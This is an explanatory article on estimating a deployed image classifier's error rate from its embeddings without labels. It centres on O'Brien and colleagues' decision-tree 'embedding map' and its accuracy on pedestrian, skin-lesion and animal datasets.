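# Estimating a deployed neural network's error rate from its embeddings, without labels

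## What is being estimated, and why are there no labels?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Before deploying a neural-network classifier, its developers run it on inputs whose correct classes, or labels, they know, and measure its error rate, which is the share of inputs it gets wrong. The error rate can change when the network is used elsewhere, with other cameras or other patients, and usually nobody can count the new mistakes because the inputs have no labels. Label-free error estimation tries to estimate the new error rate from these unlabelled inputs and the data recorded during the original test.

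Skin cancer detection is one example. HAM10000 is a collection of 10,015 close-up images of pigmented skin lesions. The images come from a referral centre in Vienna that specialises in high-risk patients and a primary-care practice in Queensland whose patients typically have severe sun damage (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, trained networks on HAM10000 to tell melanoma from benign lesions, then ran them on a second collection, SIIM-ISIC, whose images vary more in hue and saturation. SIIM-ISIC stood in for the clinics where such a network might be deployed. It had labels, but the researchers used them only to check their estimate.

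Performance can fall a long way across a change like this. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2019 skin-lesion challenge. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes) dropped from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on images closer to clinical variety, according to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially hard, so unfamiliar-looking images explain only part of the drop. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) moved a classifier from two curated collections to smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes, fell from 74.3% to 54.9%.

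### What counts as an error

The labelled test set consists of inputs with known correct answers, drawn from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Operating data are the unlabelled inputs that the network receives, or will receive, in deployment. The error rate, also called the failure rate, is the share of inputs the network gets wrong.

For a yes/no classifier there are two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong. Suppose a melanoma classifier goes through a test set of 1,000 lesions, 100 of them melanomas, with this result:

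| | Network answers "melanoma" | Network answers "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (100) | 60 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| Benign (900) | 72 false positives | 828 true negatives |

The error rate is (40 + 72) / 1,000, or 11.2%. A network that always answered "benign" would have a lower error rate, 10%, but would find no melanomas. A missed melanoma endangers the patient in a way that a false alarm does not, so O'Brien and colleagues estimate the share of each of the four outcomes and not only the overall error rate.

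A neural network computes its answer in layers. All the layers but the last turn the image into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and the last layer turns that list into a prediction. The embedding has 4,096 entries in two of the network designs that O'Brien and colleagues used and 1,664 in the third, so each image becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions. The network produces an embedding for every input, whether or not anybody knows the right answer, so researchers can compare the positions of the test images with those of the new images.

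### Why the labels are missing

Labeling is expensive and takes experts' time. For more than half of the lesions in HAM10000, the label came from pathology, where a specialist examined the lesion after it was cut out. Other labels came from microscopy of living skin or from two experts who independently gave the same unequivocal benign diagnosis. Some moles were labeled on the evidence that they hadn't changed over a year and a half or over three follow-up visits. No clinic will do this for every image just to measure its software's error rate. Doctors already perform dozens of unnecessary biopsies for each melanoma they find, according to *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*.

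When labels do arrive, they are often late. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and it learns of a loan default months after the decision to lend (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*). In hospitals, labels for a deployed sepsis predictor typically take days to weeks because they depend on medical coding or chart review (*Validation is not enough*). For eye melanoma, the wait for outcomes such as metastasis is months to years (*Uveal Melanoma Ground Truth Labeling in Machine Learning*).

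Some labels never arrive, and the ones that do can be a skewed sample. For example, a clinic sends suspicious lesions to a pathologist. If the network and the doctor both mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole, the clinic gets no pathology report showing the error, at least not until much later.

A hospital also has to decide whether to use a classifier before the classifier has a track record there. It may well have an archive of its own images, which take little compute to run through the network, but it doesn't have the correct labels for them.

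Safety engineering makes this early decision harder to avoid. Functional-safety standards such as ISO 26262 (for road vehicles) and IEC 61508 (for electronic safety systems more generally) use techniques that link each required behaviour to a piece of code, test the code's branches, and have people review it. O'Brien (2022), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, argues that these techniques are difficult or impossible to apply directly to a network, because nobody can find its failure cases by reading the learned weights. Much of the evidence must therefore come from performance measured in the conditions of use. Tests on old data are a weak guide to that performance. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a non-binding discussion document from the US regulator of medical devices, describes retrospective tests and static benchmarks as "not designed to predict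 behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Risk calculations also depend on performance in use. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, multiply the probability of each outcome by its cost, and the probabilities have to be those of the deployed system.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

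A distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the test set and the one that produces the operating data. If x is an input and y is its correct answer, the process can be described by a joint probability P(x, y), which factors as either P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y). Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes and which stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons of them. The error rate changes because the proportions of easy and hard inputs are different, or because some inputs are unlike any in the test set.

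Under label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while P(x | y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes this case for a deployed classifier. For example, the melanoma network from the table fails on 40% of melanomas and 8% of benign lesions. In a specialist clinic where 300 of every 1,000 lesions are melanomas, it makes 120 + 56 = 176 errors per 1,000 lesions, a rate of 17.6%. In a screening programme with 10 melanomas per 1,000 lesions, the rate is about 8.3%, even though the network and the appearance of each class are the same.

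The overall error rate can also stay the same while the rates of particular kinds of error change. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with three classes, A, B and C. The classifier gets a quarter of each class wrong, and it mistakes some Cs for As but never a B for an A. When Cs replace some of the Bs, the error rate remains 25%, but the share of non-A inputs that the classifier correctly labels as not A drops from 7/8 to 13/16.

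Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a moved threshold, where a measured value that used to count as positive no longer does. HAM10000 counts melanoma in situ, the non-invasive form, as melanoma. A clinic that reserved the word for invasive tumours would make some of the network's right answers wrong. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions the extreme case, a yes/no task in which the two answers are swapped. An error rate of 11.2% would become 88.8%, but the images and their embeddings would not change, so no method that uses only unlabelled inputs can work for every shift.

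Researchers disagree about how often concept shift happens. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports that an influential 2012 survey considered some forms of it rare and perhaps impossible to tackle, but finds no reason to believe they are rare.

It can be hard to tell which shift has occurred. Leest and colleagues describe a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening activity can drop in the same way for two different reasons, and the recorded inputs alone do not show which one applies. If people listen less, more of them really are about to leave, which is plausibly covariate shift. If a database fault records zero activity for people who are listening as much as ever, there is no change in who leaves. A recorded zero then no longer means what it meant in the test data, so the relation between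 input and answer has changed.

### The estimate to beat

The simplest estimate of a deployed network's error rate is its error rate on the test set. If the network got 11.2% wrong in testing, the estimate is 11.2% for the new clinic and every other clinic. O'Brien and colleagues call this the naive baseline, and it is also common practice. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that the test accuracy used to justify deployment often overstates the network's accuracy afterwards.

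The natural way to judge an estimate is by its estimation error, the gap in percentage points between the estimated and observed error rates. In the 2019 skin-lesion challenge, the naive approach would have misestimated balanced accuracy by 23.2 points. With no shift, it is off only by sampling noise. For a random test set of 1,000 inputs and an error rate near 11%, that noise has a standard error of about one point, so much smaller differences between methods mean little.

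Leest and colleagues compared the naive estimate, which assumes no change, with reweighting, which averages the labelled results again with more weight on the sorts of input that have become common. They measured each method's error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. When listening habits changed, the naive estimate was off by 0.12 and reweighting by only 0.01. When a simulated database fault caused the shift, the naive estimate was off by 0.09 and reweighting by 0.16. This was a single illustration with one model, but it shows that correcting for the wrong kind of shift can be worse than making no correction.

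### Batch estimates, single errors and shift alarms

Three tasks share much of the same machinery, and it is easy to take success at one for success at another.

A batch estimate is a single error rate for a whole set of inputs, such as "about 14% of last month's answers were wrong." It can be accurate without identifying which answers were wrong. For example, if every image in a batch has a 20% chance of being misclassified, 20% is the best possible estimate, even though each image is more likely to be classified correctly than not.

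Flagging single errors means identifying which answers are doubtful so that a doctor can check them. A method can rank images well from most to least doubtful without providing an estimate of whether the network is wrong on 5% or 25% of all the images.

Shift detection tests whether the operating data differ from the test data. Out-of-distribution detection works on individual inputs and flags those the network was not built to classify, such as a picture of a bird given to a network that classifies only cats and dogs. An alarm from either may be a good reason to stop and check, but it does not measure the error rate. In the screening programme above, a detector could correctly report a shift even though the error rate had fallen from 11.2% to 8.3%. Leest and colleagues note that engineers fall back on drift measures when labels are missing, even though these correlate only weakly with actual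 losses in performance. A short delay in updating one important column may do much more harm than a fault that blanks out a whole group of columns.

O'Brien and colleagues test and score the first two tasks separately. They fit a decision tree to the test-set embeddings and use it to estimate outcome shares for a whole batch. They then test whether the same tree can pick out individual misclassified images.

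## How does a decision tree turn embeddings into an error-rate estimate?

A decision tree uses a series of yes/no comparisons to sort inputs into groups called leaves. O'Brien and colleagues record how often the network failed on the test inputs in each leaf. They then count how many operating inputs reach each leaf and average the failure rates, weighted by those counts. This kind of averaging was used before trees were used to form the groups, and it is easiest to follow when the groups are defined by conditions people can name, such as speed or brightness.

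### Reweighting by known conditions

O'Brien and three co-authors worked out the averaging in 2020 for a small network that moves a simulated robot towards a goal while an obstacle crosses its path. Each run has three conditions: the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), the time at which it starts moving (0 to 10 seconds) and the distance to the goal (0 to 50 inches). The researchers drew each condition evenly from its range for 100,000 test runs. The robot succeeded in 90.35% of them, fell short of the goal without hitting anything in 4.18%, and collided with the obstacle in 5.47%.

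The failures were concentrated in certain conditions. Every collision happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. The robot fell short of the goal only when the obstacle moved at 0.80 inches per second or less, because the network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass, and a slow obstacle used up the time. The overall collision rate of 5.47% is therefore accurate only for a mix of conditions similar to the test's.

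To predict the rate for another mix, the researchers cut each condition into ten equal bands. This gave 1,000 cells with about 100 test runs in each. For each cell r they recorded s(r), the share of its test runs that succeeded. If p(r) is the probability that a run in the new conditions falls in cell r, the estimate is

success rate ≈ Σ p(r) × s(r), summed over all the cells.

The same sum gives the collision rate if s(r) is the share of runs that ended in a collision. Suppose that in use the goals will always lie between 30 and 50 inches. The cells in that range held 40% of the test runs and will now hold all of them, so each cell counts 2.5 times as much. All the collisions were in those cells, so the estimated collision rate rises from 5.47% to about 13.7%. If the goals lie between 0 and 30 inches instead, the estimate is zero. Neither estimate requires new runs. The researchers later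 simulated both cases, and their estimates were within two percentage points of the results.

The cells must be small enough that the failure rate is roughly even within each one. The slowest speed band runs from 0 to 1 inch per second, but the robot fell short only at speeds up to 0.80. If most operating runs in that band had speeds near 0.9, the band's average would overestimate their failure rate.

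The method also requires knowing how often each condition will occur in use, and this information is often missing. O'Brien gives the example of a car's vision network tested in Palo Alto and deployed in Seattle, where weather records could supply the frequencies without anybody recording or labelling new images. Every cell needs at least one test run, which gets harder as conditions are added. With ten bands per condition, three conditions make 1,000 cells and six make a million. The derivation also assumes that the listed conditions include everything that affects the outcome. This is true in the simulation but not for photographs, because countless images fit a description such as "a tree in the rain".

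O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, applied the same sum to a network that detects pedestrians in street photographs. They had nine candidate conditions, including weather, time of day and the number of people in the picture, and far too few test images to cross all nine. So they ranked the conditions by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A condition's score was its mutual information with the network's misses, minus its mutual information with each condition already chosen:

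score(C) = I(misses; C) − Σ I(chosen condition; C).

The subtraction keeps out conditions that mostly repeat earlier ones. Image brightness ranked first and time of day only fifth, presumably because dark pictures are usually taken at night.

To decide how many conditions to keep, the researchers randomly split the test set in half, used the cells of one half to estimate the miss rate in the other, and repeated this 50 times for each number of conditions. The average error was smallest with three conditions: brightness in ten bands, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and whether the scene was a city street, a residential area or a highway. Together, these make 60 cells.

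Even 60 cells divided some of the test data too finely. The test set had 11,169 pedestrians outside the road but only 484 in it, an average of about 16 for each of the 30 in-road cells, and some cells had none. The researchers assigned the empty cells a miss rate of 100%, which makes the estimate more cautious.

The frequencies also took human work. One of the new datasets had no record of scene type, so the researchers labelled 100 of its 1,031 images by hand and assumed the rest had the same mix. They then multiplied the scene frequencies by the brightness frequencies, which is correct only if scene type and brightness are independent. Conditions that nobody had listed, such as a different camera or a different mounting position on the car, had no effect on the estimate.

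O'Brien gives two reasons for moving from named conditions to embeddings. Labels for the conditions are not always available, and neither are the conditions' frequencies in the new setting. Embeddings help with both problems. A hospital can measure how often images fall in each region by running its image archive through the network and counting. Nobody has to decide in advance which conditions, such as brightness, matter, because the final layer receives only the embedding, so anything in an image that affects the network's answer must first affect the embedding.

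An input's embedding doesn't determine its correct answer. Two lesions can have identical embeddings, and so get the same answer from the network, even though one is a melanoma and the other is a mole. The network can therefore be right on some inputs in a region of embedding space and wrong on others, and estimating its failure rate in that region requires labelled test inputs.

### Fitting the tree to the test set

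The first step is to run the labelled test set through the network and save the embeddings. DenseNet, one of the network designs in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, produces a separate list of numbers at each point of a grid laid over the image. The researchers average these lists to get one embedding per image.

Each test input then gets a tag with its outcome, which for a yes/no classifier is true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative. Only this step uses the correct answers.

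Next comes the tree itself, which takes the embedding as input and has the outcome tag as its target. Each node compares one dimension of the embedding with a threshold, for example "dimension 803 is at most 0.5". The fitting procedure selects the comparison with the largest information gain, which is the drop in entropy from before the split to after it. Entropy measures how mixed a group is:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

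where p(a) is the share of the group with outcome a. A group with only one outcome has an entropy of zero.

If, for simplicity, we count only right and wrong answers, a test set of 1,000 inputs with 80 errors has an entropy of 0.402 bits. Suppose one comparison sends 850 inputs with 26 errors one way and 150 inputs with 54 errors the other way. The two groups have failure rates of 3.1% and 36%, and their average entropy, weighted by size, is 0.309 bits. The information gain is the difference, 0.093 bits. A comparison that left an 8% failure rate on both sides would have an information gain of zero.

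The procedure then repeats the search within each of the two groups, and again within the groups that result. It is greedy, meaning it picks the best comparison at each step without looking ahead. With thousands of dimensions to choose from, some comparisons will separate errors from correct answers in the test set by chance. To reduce this overfitting, the researchers limit the tree to ten comparisons on any path.

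With four outcomes instead of two, the first comparisons in the tree are likely to go towards reconstructing the network's own answer, which is already known for every input. For example, suppose a test set has 500 "yes" answers and 500 "no" answers, with 30 of each wrong. The four outcomes have an entropy of 1.33 bits, and a split that only separated the "yes" answers from the "no" answers would gain 1 bit. Fitting a separate tree for each answer would save the first comparisons for the errors. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), which also fits decision trees to predict a network's failures, gives another reason to treat classes separately, which is that failures can vary greatly from class to class and practitioners may want to understand each class's failures on their own.

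Once the tree is finished, every test input belongs to exactly one leaf. If leaf l contains N(l) test inputs, the probability of outcome a in that leaf is estimated as

p(a | l) = (number of test inputs in leaf l with outcome a) / N(l).

O'Brien and colleagues call the fitted tree, with these frequencies attached, an embedding map.

### The tested region of each leaf

A tree assigns every input to a leaf, however strange the input is. A photograph of a bird given to a melanoma tree would end up in some leaf and be assigned that leaf's failure rate. To limit this, O'Brien and colleagues draw a boundary around the part of each leaf where test inputs fell.

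Suppose the path to a leaf has two comparisons: dimension 17 is above 2.0, and dimension 803 is at most 0.5. Among the test inputs in that leaf, dimension 17 runs from 2.1 to 3.8 and dimension 803 from 0.1 to 0.4. Those two ranges are the tested region. An operating input with a value of 5.2 on dimension 17 follows the same path to the same leaf, but it falls outside the tested region, so its outcome counts as unknown. An input with a value of 2.05 is unknown too, because it lies in the narrow gap between the threshold and the lowest test value. In general, for a leaf l whose path uses the set of dimensions d(l), an operating input is inside the tested region if

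min ≤ its value on dimension d ≤ max, for every d in d(l),

where min and max are the lowest and highest values among the test inputs in that leaf.

This region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, although the researchers call it a convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For test points at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the convex hull is the diagonal line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2), while the box is the whole square from 0 to 2 on both axes. An operating input at (0, 2) is inside the box even though no test input is near that corner.

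The box also leaves most of the embedding unrestricted. A path has at most ten comparisons, so the box restricts at most ten dimensions, and fewer if the path uses the same dimension twice. In a 4,096-dimensional embedding, that leaves at least 4,086 dimensions unrestricted. An image can have values in those dimensions that no test image had and still count as inside the tested region. Being inside the region therefore means only that the input resembles the test images on the few dimensions that helped to sort the test outcomes.

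Checking every dimension this way would not work, though. Suppose a leaf has n test inputs and a new input arrives from the same source. If the values on a dimension vary continuously, the new value has a 2/(n + 1) chance of being lower or higher than all n test values, which is about 4% for a leaf with 50 test inputs. With ten independent dimensions, about a third of such inputs would fall outside the box on at least one dimension, and with thousands of dimensions nearly all would. In a leaf with 600 test inputs, ten dimensions would exclude only about 3%. Some unknown outcomes are therefore to be expected even without a shift, especially in small leaves.

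### From leaves to an error rate

With the map complete, the operating inputs go through the network and then through the tree. Each one ends up either in the tested region of a leaf or in an extra category for unknown outcomes. If M(l) of the M operating inputs fall in the tested region of leaf l, that leaf's weight is

p(l) = M(l) / M,

and the estimated share of outcome a in the operating data is

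p(a) = Σ p(a | l) p(l), summed over the leaves.

The calculation is the same as in the robot example, except that it uses leaves instead of cells and a count instead of known frequencies. The unknown share (the fraction of operating inputs outside every tested region) stays separate from the sum.

Here is an invented example with four leaves. The test set has 1,000 inputs and 80 errors, and there are 2,000 operating inputs.

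| Leaf | Test inputs | Test errors | Failure rate | Operating inputs | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 6 | 1% | 600 | 30% | 0.3 points |
| B | 250 | 20 | 8% | 500 | 25% | 2.0 points |
| C | 100 | 24 | 24% | 400 | 20% | 4.8 points |
| D | 50 | 30 | 60% | 300 | 15% | 9.0 points |
| Outside | none | none | unknown | 200 | 10% | unknown |

The contributions add up to 16.1%, or 322 expected errors among the 2,000 inputs. Another 10% of the inputs have unknown outcomes, so the estimated error rate ranges from 16.1%, if the network gets all of those right, to 26.1%, if it gets them all wrong. The naive estimate is 8%.

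The estimate doubled because the inputs are distributed differently across the leaves, while the failure rate of each leaf is the same for both columns of counts. Leaf A's share of the inputs fell from 60% in the test set to 30% in the operating data, and leaf D's rose from 5% to 15%. Leaf D now accounts for more than half of the expected errors, and its failure rate comes from just 50 test inputs, so an unrepresentative sample there would noticeably change the total.

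The range from 16.1% to 26.1% covers every possible result for the 200 unknown inputs, but it holds only if the failure rates in the four leaves are exactly right, so it is not a confidence interval. If leaf D's true failure rate in the new clinic were 90%, the error rate would be between 20.6% and 30.6%.

O'Brien and colleagues report both ends of the range, as an optimistic and a cautious estimate. Their 2021 method gave only the cautious one, because it assigned the maximum loss to untested conditions. Assuming that the unknown inputs fail as often as the rest would give 322 errors in 1,800 inputs, or 17.9%, but average performance is a poor assumption for inputs unlike anything in the test set. The researchers suggest considering the share of unknown inputs when deciding whether to deploy the network, because a large share means the test set did not cover the new conditions.

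The same sum works for each kind of outcome. If 25 of the 30 errors in leaf D are missed melanomas, then p(false negative | D) is 50%, and leaf D contributes 7.5 points to the estimated share of missed melanomas. Adding the estimated shares of true positives and false negatives estimates how common melanoma is among the new patients, apart from those with unknown outcomes. The method based on named conditions needed these class frequencies as an input.

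O'Brien and colleagues also use the map to flag individual answers. They predict that the network is wrong on any operating input in a leaf where it failed on more than half of the test inputs. In the example, this rule flags all 300 inputs in leaf D. About 180 of them would be errors and 120 would be false alarms, while the other 142 expected errors, in leaves A, B and C, would go unflagged.

### What the tree can add to the final layer

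A decision tree can add information to the network's confidence score, even though both are computed from the same embedding, because the final layer discards most of the embedding's detail. In a two-class network, the final layer multiplies each dimension by a weight and adds up the results, and the confidence score depends only on that total. Embeddings with the same total get the same confidence, wherever they lie.

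Suppose an embedding has two dimensions and the final layer adds them together. Images at (3, 0) and (0, 3) both total 3, so the network is equally confident about them. Suppose also that the second dimension responds to purple ink on the skin. O'Brien cites a study in which skin markings in one such ink, gentian violet, increased a network's false positives for melanoma. If almost all the test images near (3, 0) were classified correctly and 40% of those near (0, 3) were wrong, a single comparison on the first dimension would separate the two groups, but no threshold on the confidence score could.

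The tree also learns from different data than the final layer, whose weights are set to fit the training images. The tree is fitted to the network's successes and failures on images that the network did not train on, which can expose a shortcut that worked in training and failed afterwards. Each comparison in the tree depends on the results of earlier ones, so the tree can represent combinations that a weighted sum cannot, such as a high value on one dimension being harmless unless another is low. In the abstract of the version they published in 2023, O'Brien and colleagues describe the map as effective at modelling complex, non-linear structures in embedding space.

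The final layer's confidence score is better than the tree at locating errors near the boundary between "melanoma" and "benign", where they tend to be common. That boundary usually cuts across all the dimensions at an angle. A tree that compares one dimension at a time can follow a slanted boundary only in steps, and ten comparisons can use at most ten of the 4,096 dimensions. A low confidence score identifies the area near the boundary directly. This is a good reason to take seriously the suggestion by O'Brien and colleagues that the embedding and the confidence score provide complementary information. The score could be added to the embedding as one more column for the tree to split on.

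Neither can recover information that earlier layers have discarded. If the network gives a certain kind of melanoma the same embedding as an ordinary mole, every comparison will treat them alike. One way around this is to take the features from a different network. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* takes them from a robust model, which need not be the network whose failures the tree predicts.

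The aim there was to explain failures, so the method first selects features by their mutual information with the failures. It then keeps only the paths that cover a large enough share of the errors and have a failure rate well above the network's average. Heatmaps and altered images help a person see what each feature responds to, such as an animal's limbs and tail. The embedding map has to keep every leaf, including those where the network almost never fails, because the error-rate estimate averages over all of them. It doesn't need readable features, but a path such as "dimension 17 above 2.0" gives a developer little idea of which images to collect next. The 60 cells of the pedestrian study were much more useful for choosing those images.

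### Choices the method leaves open

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their depth limit of ten was arbitrary. They tried few other depths because the first results were good and the trees stopped growing before reaching the maximum of 1,024 leaves. With a test set of 1,000, that many leaves would average less than one input each. A deeper tree separates easy inputs from hard ones more finely, but each leaf has fewer inputs from which to measure its failure rate. Its boxes are also smaller and have more dimensions to check, so more of the operating data counts as unknown.

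The procedure used to choose the number of conditions in the pedestrian study would also work for choosing the tree's depth: fit the tree on half of the test set, estimate the error rate of the other half, and repeat for several depths. But both halves come from the same source, where the naive estimate is already good, so the chosen depth might not be the best one after a shift. If the records allow it, splitting the test set by hospital or camera would be a harder and more relevant test.

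The researchers also suggest trying random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a slightly different sample of the data. A single greedy tree can change substantially if a few test inputs change, and averaging would reduce that instability. However, it would complicate the unknown share, because each tree has its own leaves and boxes. An input might be inside the tested region of 60 trees and outside that of 40. Users of the method would have to choose how many trees are enough to count an input as known, or treat the fraction of trees as a measure of how familiar the input is.

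The method may in any case need to measure how familiar an input is, but the box gives only a yes or a no. An input just outside the box counts as no more familiar than one far away, and an input in an empty corner of the box counts as no less familiar than one surrounded by test inputs. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not clear that their boundary is always appropriate, and propose measuring the distance to the test inputs instead. Using distance requires further decisions, including how to measure it in thousands of dimensions and where to set the cut-off.

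The embedding does not have to come from the layer just before the answer. That layer is the obvious first choice because the final prediction depends on nothing else, but earlier layers may keep differences between images that it has lost. *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (2024) trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and measured how well each layer separated the classes left out of training. The deepest layer was not always the best, contrary to the common belief that deeper layers are always more useful. Across six networks and two datasets, one of photographs and one of calligraphy, the best layer for a given network was usually the same on both datasets. Higher classification accuracy did not always go with better separation of the unseen classes. Separating new classes is a different task from predicting errors, so these results do not show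 which layer would suit an embedding map. They do suggest that developers should compare several layers, and that the layer chosen for a network might still suit it when its data change.

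## How close did the tree's estimates come to observed error?

In most of the pedestrian tests, the lower of the tree's two estimates was within three percentage points of the observed error rate. On skin lesions and animals, it was often much further off. In the worst case, the estimate was about 12% when the network was wrong on 41% of the images. These figures are hard to recover because O'Brien and colleagues reported most of their results as a score on which even a poor estimate looks good. Their earlier results, from the method based on named conditions, are easier to read and provide a comparison.

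### Estimates from named conditions

O'Brien and three co-authors checked their robot estimates in four new sets of conditions, with 100,000 new simulated runs in each. Two used the near and far ranges of goals. The other two drew the obstacle's speed from a bell curve centred on 3 inches per second, which made the slowest obstacles more common. In all four, the estimated shares of successes, shortfalls and collisions were within two percentage points of the observed shares.

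With that many runs, sampling noise is only about a tenth of a point, so most of the remaining error probably came from the size of the cells. The estimates were worse for the bell curves, and the researchers expect finer cells to improve them. The slowest speed band is a likely cause of the larger errors. The simulation set negative speeds to zero, so the obstacle never moved in about 7% of the bell-curve runs, whereas the original test runs were spread evenly across the band.

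Street photographs proved harder. For the pedestrian study, O'Brien and colleagues tested a ready-made object detector on 10,000 images from Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD), a collection of American street scenes. They used another 70,000 BDD images as operating data and divided them into four settings by time (day or night) and number of pedestrians (fewer than five, or five or more). The detector's recall, the share of pedestrians it found, ranged from 47% to 87%.

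The recall estimates were off by 0.5 to 2.5 points for pedestrians outside the road and by 2 to 5 points for pedestrians in it. These ranges exclude one large error, for big groups in the road at night, where the observed recall came from a single image. All the in-road estimates were too low, which the researchers attributed to having counted empty in-road cells as certain failures.

They then applied the same 60 cells to two datasets from other sources: JAAD, recorded in North America and Europe, and Cityscapes, recorded in 50 German cities. The estimates were off by about 10 points, and the best by 5. Recall was higher than estimated on JAAD and lower than estimated on Cityscapes, so no single correction would have fixed both. The split-half check within the test set had given an average error of only 0.63 points, which was a poor guide to the error on images from other sources.

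### Fifteen cases

O'Brien and colleagues designed the embedding study to deal with moves from one dataset to another. It covers three tasks, each with two classes:

- Pedestrian or background, in small square patches cut from street scenes. The test set came from BDD, and the outside datasets were Cityscapes and JAAD.
- Melanoma or benign lesion, with HAM10000 as the test set and SIIM-ISIC (ISIC for short) as the outside dataset.
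- Animal or object. The test set came from STL10, a collection of small daytime photographs. The outside datasets were CODaN, which includes night scenes, and CIFAR-10, whose images have a third of the resolution in each direction.

For each task, the researchers fine-tuned three image networks of the 2010s, VGG, AlexNet and DenseNet, already trained on the large ImageNet collection. Pairing three networks with each of five outside datasets gives 15 cases, which are not independent because they share nine fine-tuned networks and nine trees. The study describes one training run for each network, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary with another run or data split.

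The fine-tuning was also light, using 8,000 image samples each for VGG and AlexNet and 3,200 for DenseNet, with both classes equally common. A developer would probably train a commercial product for longer, and its errors might occur on different inputs.

### Turning the scores back into error rates

The study gives most of its results as F1 scores. F1 usually measures how well a set of yes/no answers matches the truth:

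F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. O'Brien and colleagues use it to compare two percentages, the network's estimated accuracy and its true accuracy. If the true accuracy is a and the estimated accuracy is p, the two overlap by whichever is smaller, and the difference between them counts as error. The score is then

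F1 = 2 min(a, p) / (a + p).

This score can be high even when the estimate is useless. If a network is wrong on 10% of its inputs (a = 0.9) and somebody estimates that it never makes a mistake (p = 1), the F1 score is 0.947.

To recover p we need the true accuracy, a, which the study mostly leaves out of its text. We can calculate a from the results on flagging single errors, where a correct answer counts as a positive. One row gives the score, s, for keeping every answer the network produced. Since s = 2a / (1 + a), the true accuracy is a = s / (2 − s).

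The study's text gives full figures for one case, DenseNet on JAAD, which can be used to check the conversion from scores to error rates. The score for keeping every answer is 0.935, which converts to an observed error rate of 12.2% (12% in the text). The tree's optimistic estimate, which counts unknown outcomes as correct, scored 0.987, which converts to 9.9% (10% in the text). Its cautious estimate, which counts them as failures, scored 0.948, which converts to 20.9% (21% in the text).

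Each score fits two possible estimates, one too high and the other too low by nearly the same amount. The optimistic error rate can never exceed the cautious one, which determines the optimistic figure for all six animal cases and for DenseNet on ISIC. For most of the rest, the table relies on the researchers' description of their charts. They report that the observed rate lies between the optimistic and cautious estimates in every case except VGG on animals, where the estimate was slightly too low. All the table's figures are calculated from the published scores, and rounding makes each uncertain by a few tenths of a point. The last column covers the older method based on named conditions, for which it is often unknown whether the estimate was too high or too low.

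| Outside dataset | Network | Observed error rate | Optimistic estimate | Cautious estimate | Older method off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | VGG | 7.3% | 4.5% | 12.4% | 3 points |
| Cityscapes | AlexNet | 10.6% | 7.7% | 18.5% | 6–7 points |
| Cityscapes | DenseNet | 24.1% | 15.6% | 32.0% | 6–7 points |
| JAAD | VGG | 5.6% | 3.3% | 13.1% | 8 points |
| JAAD | AlexNet | 9.7% | 7.1% | 22.0% | 12 points |
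| JAAD | DenseNet | 12.2% | 9.9% | 20.9% | 8 points |
| ISIC | VGG | 20.6% | 9.6% | 30.3% | 13–16 points |
| ISIC | AlexNet | 21.6% | 16.7% | 30.5% | 11–13 points |
| ISIC | DenseNet | 41.1% | 11.7% | 48.9% | 3 points |
| CODaN | VGG | 9.7% | 0.2% | 8.4% | no estimate |
| CODaN | AlexNet | 19.7% | 2.0% | 17.0% | no estimate |
| CODaN | DenseNet | 11.7% | 0.8% | 19.9% | no estimate |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 8.1% | 0.2% | 4.7% | no estimate |
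| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 15.2% | 2.0% | 15.2% | no estimate |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 9.7% | 0.4% | 16.7% | no estimate |

On the pedestrian datasets, the optimistic estimate is off by less than 3 points in five of the six cases. The older method was usually off by 6 to 12 points on the same datasets.

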